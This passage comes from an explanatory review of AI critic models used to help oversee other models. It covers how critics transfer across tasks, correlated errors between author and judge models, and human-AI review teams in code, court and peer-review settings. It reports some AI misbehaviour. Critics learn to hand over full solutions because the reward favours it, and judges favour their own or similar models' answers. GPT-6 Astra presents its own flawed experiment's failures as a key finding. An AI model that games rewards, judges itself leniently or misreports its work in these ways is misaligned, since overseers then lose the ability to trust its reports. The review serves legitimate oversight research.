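| Critique-RL | Competition mathematics | 12.7 | Applying theorems | 2.0 |
| Python critic | Python tasks | 5.2 | Nine other languages | 2.0 |
| Caddie, Wikipedia search | Questions with several steps | 10.8 | Web research | 7.4 |
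| Caddie, Wikipedia search | Questions with several steps | 10.8 | Shop customer service | 4.1 |

Gains shrink most when the critic needs knowledge that its training didn't provide. Arithmetic word problems require much the same skills as the mathematics used to train Critique-RL, while a question about finance or physics may depend on a theorem that the critic has never applied. Checking each step and trying special cases are useful in both mathematics and programming, which may be why RefCritic's advice was more useful for code than for science. A stronger underlying model might narrow this gap, since it would start critic training with more knowledge.

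Transfer also depends on the kind of mistake. Agents can repeat a failed action or stop too early in Python, in other programming languages and in customer service, so advice about such behaviour can transfer even when the critic knows little about the subject. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately limited their critic to general guidance. When they also trained it to give detailed suggestions, the agents it advised solved slightly fewer tasks, probably because a small critic could not reproduce the stronger model's technical advice.

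Varied training material also seems to help. Gandhi and colleagues trained one critic on the work of a single agent and another on the work of two. The first critic raised success by 6.2 points for one test agent but only 1.8 for the other, while the second raised it by 5.2 and 5.0. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that their simpler critics worked for one author model and failed for another. In both studies, the critics had learned partly from the tendencies of particular models.

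Finally, the new task needs a similar standard of success. Critics transferred partly from mathematics to programming because answers in both were either right or wrong. The benchmark critic failed on real software work even though both tasks involved programming. A developer who knows only that a critic was trained on similar subjects may therefore overestimate how well it will do. These explanations fit the results, but the studies changed several things at once, so nobody has yet measured how much each factor matters.

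### Helping a model and helping a person

These experiments measure whether a model gives better answers after reading a critique, or whether a critic's verdicts and scores are accurate. They don't test whether critiques help a person judge better, and a critique can improve an answer without explaining what was wrong with it.

The simplest way for the critic to earn reward is to supply the solution. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they tried their method on step-by-step mathematics. After a few hundred rounds of training, the critic increasingly wrote solutions that the answering model could follow directly. The reward encourages this because if the critic can solve the problem and the answering model copies the solution, the answer will always be right. If the critic only gives a helpful hint, the answering model still has work to do and can make mistakes.

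The researchers expect less of this on tasks where the agent must gather information, because the critic can't know what the agent will find. But some of the advice in their examples goes well beyond criticism. In one web research task, the critic gave the agent the exact title of the paper it was looking for. In a customer service task, it specified which function to call and the number of the item to return.

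Gandhi and colleagues measured how much code an agent copied from its critic when the critic was Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 40.6% of the Python tasks when the critic could suggest specific changes, and 26.8% when it could give only general guidance. But with specific suggestions, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic in 23 of the 50 tasks they examined, compared with one in 50 with general guidance. Judged by the agent's success rate, which is the usual measure, the critic was therefore better when it did more of the work itself.

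A complete solution from the critic could still help a reviewer, who might compare it with the original answer and look into any differences. But a reviewer who can't tell whether the original is correct may find the critic's solution just as hard to check. They may then accept it because it seems confidently written, without learning where the original went wrong.

Critics may also learn to recommend more changes than a reviewer needs. Xie and colleagues measured how similar programs were before and after revision, with identical programs scoring 1. The average similarity was 0.48 when the model criticised its own work and 0.31 with the CTRL critic, which more often led to major rewrites. Rewriting a program from scratch can be the quickest way for a model to pass the tests, but a person who wants to know whether the original program works would gain more from one failing input, such as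 the neighbouring directory in the file-path example.

A critique can also help a person yet earn no reward. For example, "check what happens when the list is empty" might lead a person straight to a bug that the answering model fails to fix. Rewarding critiques based on the revised answers therefore selects for critiques that suit a particular model, which may need different information than a human reviewer does.

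RefCritic provides some evidence that training critics only on whole solutions also helps them locate errors, a skill that would be directly useful to people. Tang and colleagues trained their critics without marking where the errors were, then tested them on ProcessBench, which measures whether a critic can find the step at which a mathematical solution goes wrong. On a score that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, the weaker model improved from 49.7 to 68.0 and the stronger one from 68.8 to 77.1. The test covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the critics could locate errors equally well in a subject they were not trained on.

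## Can a critic keep up with harder answers and stronger authors?

A critic that knows a subject well can still become less useful over time, because the models it reviews keep improving and their remaining mistakes tend to be subtler. Saunders and colleagues studied this in 2022 by having models of five different strengths criticise their own topic-based summaries, so the critic improved along with the author.

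Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Contractors could find no flaw in over 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Even when contractors had found a flaw, any given critic was less likely to write a helpful critique if the summary came from a stronger model. But as models got stronger, their ability to critique improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise, so stronger models more often gave helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries.

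The researchers had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. It was less consistent on their artificial tasks, where a program checked the critiques. Their models had learned both roles by imitation, and the researchers didn't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning. Contractors decided which summaries had flaws, so the results leave out any flaw that people systematically overlook.

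### Telling that an answer is bad and explaining why

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model. Generation (G) is writing an answer, discrimination (D) is judging whether an answer has flaws, and critique (C) is describing a flaw so that a person can recognise it. They call the differences between these abilities "gaps".

| Gap | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|
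| GD: discrimination exceeds generation | The model can tell which of its own answers are poor |
| GC: critique exceeds generation | The model's critiques help people pick out its poor answers |
| CD: discrimination exceeds critique | The model can detect poor answers without being able to show people what is wrong |

The CD gap matters most for oversight. Suppose a model gives a program a low score because of a security hole, but its critique only covers variable names. A reviewer who reads the critique may approve the program, even though the model had detected that something was wrong. The developer could use the score instead, but then people would have to trust a judgement they can't check. If the gap were closed, reviewers would get the reasons behind every low score.

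The researchers compared the abilities on one scale by treating each as a way of choosing between two answers the model wrote to the same question. For discrimination, the model chooses the answer it considers less likely to contain flaws. For critique, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious each valid criticism is, and the answer with the less serious criticism is chosen. Generation is the model's average answer. Using the same question for both answers prevents a discriminator from scoring well just by recognising hard questions.

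One measure of success is how often people prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one. If the ordinary answer is the first of the two, even a perfect method scores only 75%. Half the time it chooses the first answer, which ties with itself and counts as half a win. A method that picks the better answer with probability p scores:

win rate = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p

In an invented example, choosing by discrimination finds the better answer 80% of the time, and choosing by critique finds it 70% of the time. Their win rates are 65% and 60%, compared with 50% for generation. The gap between generation and discrimination (GD) is therefore 15 points, the gap between generation and critique (GC) is 10, and the gap between critique and discrimination (CD) is 5.

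For summaries, larger models were better at both discrimination and critique, but critique lagged discrimination by roughly the same amount at every model size (a positive CD gap). The gap was also positive for a logic puzzle, in which a critique had to name a condition that the answer violated, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have narrowed as models grew, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that it would close in general.

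Critique can do better than discrimination because a person checks the critique. A model can point out a flaw that it rates as unlikely, and the critique counts as a success if the person confirms the flaw, while a discriminator has no such check. The researchers regard this as a real advantage of involving people.

A positive gap, however, doesn't prove that the model has detected a flaw it fails to express. A discriminator might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries are often flawed and give a low score without detecting any specific flaw. No critique could then usefully explain the score.

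McAleese and colleagues found another complication when they looked for a similar gap in CriticGPT. They had trained classifiers, called discriminators, to tell altered code from unaltered code, using many additional examples of good and bad code to make them as accurate as possible. If a discriminator detected everything a model could detect, a critic should rarely find bugs that it missed. But in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

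The discriminators' scores also predicted the critics' performance poorly. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to reveal what a model can detect, and they left the gap to future work. Part of the 54% may reflect the different conditions. A critic can make several comments and gets credit if any of them names the bug, while a discriminator must give a single verdict. Writing out comments also gives a critic more computation.

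This makes a small CD gap hard to interpret. If a discriminator and a critic each detect 70 of 100 bugs, the gap is zero. But they might detect the same 70, or miss entirely different bugs and detect all 100 between them. To find out what a critic leaves out, a developer has to compare the two case by case.

### Choosing between two competition programs

McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critiques help people judge better. They used hard programming problems similar to those in CodeContests, with tests that show whether a program is correct. They had ChatGPT attempt each problem many times, then paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct and could not run the code.

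Contractors who saw a critique of each program chose slightly better than those who saw none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contractors became much less accurate as the problems got harder, so a good critic had plenty of room to help.

The researchers suspect the cause was that more computing went into finding the programs than into critiquing them. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, finding one correct program takes about 200 attempts on average, while the critic writes only one critique of each program in the pair. The many attempts also produce many wrong programs, some of which will look convincing. A critic about as capable as the model that wrote such a program has to find the error in a single try, on a problem it could hardly ever solve itself.

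McAleese and colleagues did not test this explanation by giving the critic more compute. They also used an early critic without its search step, so a better one might have helped. The contractors were also more limited than in the main experiments, where they could run code and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Here they could not test a critique's claims. If the critic reported problems in both programs, as its training encouraged, they would have had to decide between two lists of claims by reading alone.

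The critics probably failed to state the right flaw, so the result doesn't contradict the idea that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. One remedy is to give the critic more computing power, for example by sampling many critiques and checking them with another model, as Shao and colleagues later did for mathematical proofs. But this only works if finding the error takes much less computing than producing the answer did.

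### Reviewing with a smaller budget

Trębacz and colleagues argue that, for ordinary software, showing that a proposed change is wrong often takes less work than writing a correct one. Writing it can require a broad search, while a critic may need only a good guess about where the change fails and a targeted check. They tested this with GPT-5.1-Codex, a model that both writes and reviews code at OpenAI.

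Researchers collected code problems that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many of these the new reviewer found with different limits on its thinking. Even when the reviewer used only a small fraction as many tokens as were used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. Raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer better at judging when it was right.

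However, the reviewer found fewer of the known problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and the difference grew as the reviewer's budget shrank. Reviewing model-written code therefore seems to take more thinking. The errors may be subtler, or the reviewer may tend to overlook mistakes that the same model makes when writing code. The two sets of code may also have differed in other ways, such as the kind of task. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

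The test probably overestimates how much a small budget can achieve, because a similar model had already found every problem in it. A reviewer with more time might also report new problems, but the test could not show whether those were real. The results therefore suggest that a model on a small budget can find the kinds of error that reviewing models already find. They provide little evidence about errors like those in the competition programs, which critics missed.

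Because the author and the reviewer are the same model, Trębacz and colleagues expect them to improve together. They watch for signs that the reviewer is losing its advantage or the author is learning to get around the review. They can't measure either directly, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in code written by Codex and in code written by people. The rates were similar enough that they saw no serious weakening of the review by December 2025.

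### Weak critics of stronger models

Human reviewers may eventually be much less capable than the models whose answers they review. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, studied this situation with pairs of models, in which a weak model criticises a strong model's answer and the strong model then revises it. The weak model doesn't have to know the right answer, because it may be enough to point out a missing condition or a special case that needs checking.

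One author was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and its critic had 3.8 billion. The pair worked on science questions from GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. On 60 AIME mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the author and a 1.7-billion-parameter one was the critic. The table gives the share of questions that the author got right with one answer, and the share for which at least one of 16 answers was right.

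| Test | One answer, no critic | One answer, weak critic | Any of 16, no critic | Any of 16, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The critic in the AIME test solved only 40.0% of the problems alone, so it was clearly weaker than the model it helped. But the gain on that test amounts to two more problems out of 60. The large gains in the last column also call for caution, because someone would still have to pick the correct answer from the 16.

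The author also writes twice for each revised answer, so it writes as many times for eight revised answers as for 16 ordinary ones. When eight revised answers are compared with 16 ordinary ones, the critic's advantage on GPQA falls to 86.4% against 83.8%, and on AIME the ordinary answers do slightly better, at 86.7% against 85.0%. On IFEval the critic's advantage remains large, at 88.1% against 77.8%.

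Jin and colleagues did not test how much the author improves by revising its answer without a critique. Saunders and colleagues made this comparison in 2022. They found that revising with a critique beat revising without one only when they chose the best of several critiques, and choosing the best of eight revisions made without critiques may have worked even better.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues took one critique from the 16 attempts at each question and had the author use it to revise all 16 answers. In one version they chose, where possible, a critique that had led the author to replace a right answer with a wrong one. On GPQA's science questions this removed the whole gain, leaving 83.3% of questions with at least one right answer. On IFEval the figure was 88.0%, and about four-fifths of the gain remained. Much of the improvement on IFEval may therefore come from rereading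 the instructions and trying again.

The researchers then trained the strong model to work without the critic. They first kept only the critiques that met a relevance standard and led to a correct revision. They then ran the strong model on its original answer twice, once with the critique and once without, and trained it so that its next-word probabilities without the critique moved closer to those with it. After each round, the updated model wrote new answers and the weak critic reviewed them.

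On IFEval, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% during training. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, with smaller Qwen models, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round.

This method also needs the correct answers to decide which critiques to keep, so a weak supervisor could not filter critiques this way on a question that nobody can reliably answer. The experiments show that a weak model's critiques can be useful to a stronger model, but they do not show how to recognise the useful ones when the answer is unknown.

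### When author and critic make the same mistakes

A critic's value also depends on which errors it misses. If it tends to be wrong about the same questions as the author, its accuracy on other questions poorly predicts how many of the author's errors it will catch.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. They build on an older measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

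k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which is 82% here.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
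| Agreement | 82% | 90% |
| k | 0 | 0.44 |

Suppose one model is the author and the other is a critic that objects whenever it would have answered differently. The critic objects to 90 of the author's 100 wrong answers if the two models' errors are independent, but to only 50 if their errors overlap, although its own accuracy is 90% in both cases.

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, extends this to multiple-choice questions. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of only their top choices. Zero still means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more.

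The researchers used CAPA to test whether models are lenient toward similar models. Nine models judged answers by 39 others to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more like itself. The correlations between similarity and score were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

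Using a critic from another company may therefore not be enough. Goel and colleagues also tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, grouped the models by accuracy, and compared only pairs from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond what chance would produce. Harder questions led to only slightly more overlap, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

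*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models that shared a developer or architecture. Some of it may be harmless, because some wrong answers are close to the right one and better models are more likely to choose them.

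More thinking doesn't necessarily remove errors that judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge, at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed more than their accuracy would explain. Even when set to high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one decision model made. The causes are unclear. The judges may read criteria too literally or share habits from their training, but some of the "errors" may only reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the grades treated as correct.

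Shared errors also undermine the common safeguard of asking several models and trusting them if they agree. Many methods of estimating accuracy from agreement assume that models err independently. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that such estimates fail when models share errors. Checking for contradictions can expose some errors, but not a false belief that several models share and apply consistently.

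Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions or grade work. A critic may have an easier task because it can examine the author's reasoning and notice a false step it might have taken itself. Saunders and colleagues' models could often criticise flaws in their own summaries, so a critic that shares the author's weaknesses can still be useful. Goel and colleagues suggest that the advantage of checking over writing may be larger when the two models differ more, but they did not test this.

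They did test a related idea by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes had overlapped less with the weak models' mistakes, even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. The weak models also seemed to pass on knowledge that the strong ones lacked. Each weak model answered some questions correctly that its strong partner got wrong after training on correct labels. When trained on the weak models' labels instead, the strong models answered 42.2% of those questions correctly.

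This might also apply to weak critics. Jin and colleagues always paired an author with a smaller critic from the same family. A critic of similar size from a different family might make more useful remarks, because it would be less likely to share the author's mistakes.

### Models that judge their own work

A model that reviews its own answers may also favour them because they are its own. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Earlier studies mostly used conversations and summaries, which have no single correct answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out this problem and uses questions with checkable answers instead. A careful test also has to compare a model's judgement of its own wrong answer with its judgement of another model's wrong answer to the same question. Otherwise a model could appear biased when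 the question is merely too hard for it.

According to *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025), stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy. Their judgements also worsen more than weaker models' do on questions they answered wrongly themselves. That is a serious weakness in a critic, because those answers most need criticism. Altering a text to disguise which model wrote it made judges more accurate, although some alterations did not help.

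Models can also overlook their own mistakes in professional work. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example, from an earlier round of the same tests, of an error a reviewer might have to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A critic that checked only whether the report matched the data would miss the error, because the runs really had failed. The critic would have to question the experiment's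 design, where GPT-6 Astra had made a mistake without noticing.

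## Do people with a critic find more errors than either alone?

If models overlook some of their own mistakes, that is a reason to keep a person in the review. Each may catch errors the other misses, and the person may also reject reported problems that aren't real. Researchers call a person who reviews an answer with the critic's comments a human-machine team. They call it complementarity when the team does better than either the person or the critic alone.

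To show complementarity, an experiment must compare the team with the person alone, to see whether the critic helps, and with the critic alone, to see whether the person adds anything. Several experiments make only one of these comparisons, and the most striking results of 2026 come from studies that compared people with models but did not test a team.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared people with and without a critic. They asked contractors to list the flaws in topic-based summaries, partly because they expected this to be the easiest task for measuring an effect. They had first tried having contractors compare answers, but this was harder to work with.

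Each question had three answers. The critic's own model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead with a hard-to-detect flaw. Six contractors who had not seen the text before reviewed the answers. Each answer went to one contractor with the critic's help and one without.

The texts were about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long, while the critic had trained only on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. The researchers chose longer texts because they expected critiques to help people more with them, and they noticed no decline in the quality of the critiques. The critic was therefore working slightly beyond its training data in length, though not in subject or type of task.

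Contractors had no time limit and had to write as many different critiques as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. For those with help, the model generated eight critiques with varying amounts of randomness, and contractors saw these with any duplicates removed. The list was sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each critique was, and contractors could see these scores. They could copy a suggestion into their own list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used.

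Contractors found about 50% more flaws with a critic's help than without it. On the model's own summaries, they criticised 78% of answers with help and 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had help. They took slightly longer, mainly because they had more critiques to write. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but contractors also found more major and critical flaws and more inaccuracies.

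Contractors could have listed more flaws only because they accepted false suggestions. The misleading answers made it possible to check this, because the person who wrote each one also described the planted flaw. That person then judged whether the reviewers had found it and whether their other critiques were valid.

| Misleading answers | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
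| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average number of valid critiques | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Average number of valid and novel critiques | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The critic clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 32 points. The difference in novel critiques is small enough to be due to chance.

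The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but contractors wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones must have risen. If the percentages cover all the critiques together, contractors wrote about 0.23 invalid critiques per answer without help and 0.39 with help. A developer who uses such reviews to rate answers would get more real flaws and more false ones, in about the same proportion. The person who wrote each answer also judged whether the critiques of it were valid. That person knew the text well but may have been reluctant to accept criticisms of anything except the planted flaw.

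The critic had learned by imitating the same pool of contractors, so Saunders and colleagues describe its help as a way to make them more careful. That help is useful, but it is weaker evidence that a critic can reveal flaws none of them would have noticed.

The experiment also had no condition in which the critic worked alone, so it can't show whether the contractors improved on the eight suggestions or would have done just as well by accepting all of them. The researchers released the suggestions and the planted flaws, so others could count how often the suggestions already included the right answer.

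### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues compared contractors alone, CriticGPT alone and contractors with CriticGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. When they worked with CriticGPT, their usual review form already contained its comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added new ones.

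Other contractors then rated the critiques. The code contained detected bugs, not inserted ones.

| Measure | Person alone | Team | CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive critiques | Fewest | About as many as CriticGPT | About as many as the team |
| Critiques with nitpicks or hallucinated problems | Fewest | In between | Most |

CriticGPT made people's reviews more thorough, but it also led them to include more false and trivial complaints. People working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer such complaints.

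Raters' overall preferences are less favourable to the team. They preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's to an unaided person's in 62.8%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that CriticGPT alone was better. But there is also no evidence here that removing false comments made the team's critiques more appealing overall than CriticGPT's.

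McAleese and colleagues looked at the human critiques to understand why people had found fewer bugs than the models. They think the main reason was that people without help wrote fewer comments. Many also lacked specialised knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers think better reviewers could surely have beaten the models of the time. But the contractors who wrote the critiques were representative of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, whom a critic is supposed to help.

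This experiment used bugs that people had already found, so its results do not show how a team would perform on errors that people normally miss. It also measured the quality of written critiques rather than the accuracy of final judgements. In the test with competition programs, critiques did not significantly improve that accuracy.

### Did the team beat the critic?

Critiques written by people working with CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. But when invented problems are also considered, McAleese and colleagues conclude that the teams moved beyond what they call the model-only frontier, the best trade-off between comprehensiveness and invented problems that models achieve alone.

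This frontier is the set of best trade-offs between comprehensiveness and spurious claims that the critic can reach alone with different settings of Force Sampling Beam Search. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a team can do better than this frontier without being more comprehensive than the critic.

| Reviewer | Comprehensive critiques | Critiques with an invented problem |
|---|---|---|
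| Critic, short critiques | 40% | 20% |
| Critic, medium critiques | 50% | 30% |
| Critic, long critiques | 60% | 45% |
| Team | 60% | 30% |

The team is as comprehensive as the critic is when it writes long critiques, but it invents problems only as often as the critic does when it writes medium ones. The critic doesn't match the team on both measures at any setting. The team's advantage over the critic is therefore visible only when both columns are considered, not in the middle column alone.

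Whether it is worth adding a human reviewer to the critic depends on how the critiques are used. If a program can easily check each complaint, the critic alone may be good enough, and it saves the cost of a reviewer. If an inexperienced rater will read the critique and might believe a false complaint, it is worth paying a reviewer to reduce the number of invented problems.

The frontier also describes only one critic, CriticGPT, from 2024. People improved on CriticGPT in the experiment, but a meta-verifier like the one for mathematical proofs might have removed many of the same false comments. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the improvement required people.

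### Why deleting comments cannot find more errors

The way contractors used the comments helps explain why the team found about as many errors as the critic. A reviewer who only deletes comments can make a critique more precise, but cannot make it mention an error that the critic missed. Let c be the share of real errors that the critic mentions, k the share of these that the reviewer keeps, and a the share of the critic's missed errors that the reviewer adds. Then:

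team recall = c × k + (1 − c) × a

Suppose the critic mentions 70% of the errors, and the reviewer keeps 95% of those comments and finds 10% of the errors the critic missed. The team's recall is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.695, almost the same as the critic's 0.7 alone, because the errors the reviewer adds roughly offset the correct comments the reviewer deletes.

The result could be quite different if the person reviewed the code before seeing any comments. Suppose the person finds 40% of the errors alone and the critic finds 70%. If their findings are independent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the errors, so their combined list contains 82%. Real reviewers and critics probably tend to miss the same difficult errors, which would reduce the benefit. The combined list would also include false complaints from both until someone checked them.

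When McAleese and colleagues paired contractors with a critic, the contractors always started from the critic's comments. This is quick and makes false claims easy to remove, but it may discourage people from searching for errors themselves. The contractors added few comments, which is consistent with this, though they may also have had little to add.

### Checking debt cases in court

A larger test of teamwork between people and AI comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which studies the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When someone is sued and does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the other side. It still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, and mistakes can easily go unnoticed with no defendant to object. The court's staff attorneys have about four minutes for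 each debt case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, while 10% had another type of error that should have reduced the amount.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks a case against seven requirements. For each one, it retrieves relevant pages and extracts quotations, and a program confirms that the quotations appear in the original files. The assistant then states whether the case satisfies the requirement and explains why, with links to the quoted passages. It runs on GPT-4.1, which was no longer a leading model in 2026.

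Like a critic, the assistant points out possible defects, and a person checks them and decides. It differs from the usual critic in that people rather than a model prepared the documents, and it also reports when nothing is wrong.

The researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. The students had up to ten minutes per case. Each group produced 204 case reviews, which the researchers compared with labels based on the majority view of three trained annotators.

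| Requirement | Defective cases | Students alone | Assistant alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and within the time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Balance of the debt proven | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Each owner of the debt documented | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
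| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration included | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone made the correct decision 88% of the time, the assistant 93% and the team 94%. The team's advantage over the students is statistically significant, and the students also worked about 26% faster with the assistant. The team did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but never by more than three points. This advantage is not statistically significant, so the evidence that the students helped the assistant is much weaker than the evidence for the reverse.

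Accuracy is also a misleading measure here because defects were rare. Only 89 of the 1,428 individual checks involved a real defect, so a reviewer who approved everything would have been right 94% of the time, as often as the team. The purpose of the review is to find defects, and the number each group found can be calculated from the rates that Worledge and colleagues publish.

| | Students alone | Team |
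|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | About 145 | About 77 |

The assistant helped students find somewhat more defects and nearly halved their false alarms. Accuracy can hide an improvement in finding defects. For example, when students checked whether the request matched the original complaint, they found 11 of the 18 defects alone and 17 with the assistant, but they also wrongly rejected a few more sound cases, so their accuracy rose by only about half a point.

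Students raised fewer false alarms with the assistant's help, whereas people in the CriticGPT experiment invented more problems when they had help. One likely reason is the type of work. The average case had about 55 pages, and a student who could not find proof of an address might wrongly conclude that it was missing. A quotation with a link to the right page shows that the proof is there. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. A critic that only reports faults could not have helped in this way, because these students needed evidence that nothing was wrong.

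Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. They gained more from following good recommendations than they lost by accepting these mistakes.

Court staff might benefit more or less than the students did. They know the work better, but they have less time and seem less inclined to reject cases. The court had rejected none of the 92 sampled requests on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The researchers designed the assistant for these seven requirements and refined it on 20 cases from the same court. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people working with an assistant designed for their task, but it doesn't test whether an assistant can help on tasks it wasn't designed for.

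### A small test with medical students

*Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Olsson, 2026) compared assessments of 12 clinical trials by medical students, by GPT-4o, and by the students using GPT-4o. Two second-year students each assessed every trial with a standard checklist, once with GPT-4o and once without, a month apart. Two ear, nose and throat specialists then graded all the assessments without being told how they had been produced.

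No two of the three conditions differed significantly on correctness, completeness, overall quality or the accuracy of the written comments. The students said that GPT-4o saved them time and helped them identify the trials' limitations. But the study had only two students and used an old model, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit, and it provides little evidence about experienced reviewers or current models.

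### Expert reviewers against newer models

Critics have improved greatly since 2024, so a person may no longer have as much to add. The most thorough recent comparison with experts is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They used 134 reviews of 124 unpublished research papers from a Harvard service that pays specialists to give authors detailed advice. King directs the institute that developed the service. These human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

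The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. In one version, it had only the instructions given to the human reviewers. In another, it had a prompt written for it and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then judged which review was better. Because reading order can influence a model's judgment, a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could also read the paper. It never preferred the human review in both orders of presentation. A model may favour another model's writing, so the researchers also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs each. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) that the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

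These are preferences, so they do not measure what share of each paper's real flaws the reviews found, and nobody had a complete list of those flaws. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI's advice.

King and Worthington's most important result for teamwork is that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources. In 2024, people invented far fewer problems than CriticGPT did, which is why they could improve its critiques by deleting comments. If a critic is now more precise than an expert, the expert may be less useful for filtering out its mistakes. But King and Worthington did not test experts working with the AI, so their results don't show whether experts would have improved the AI reviews or made them worse.

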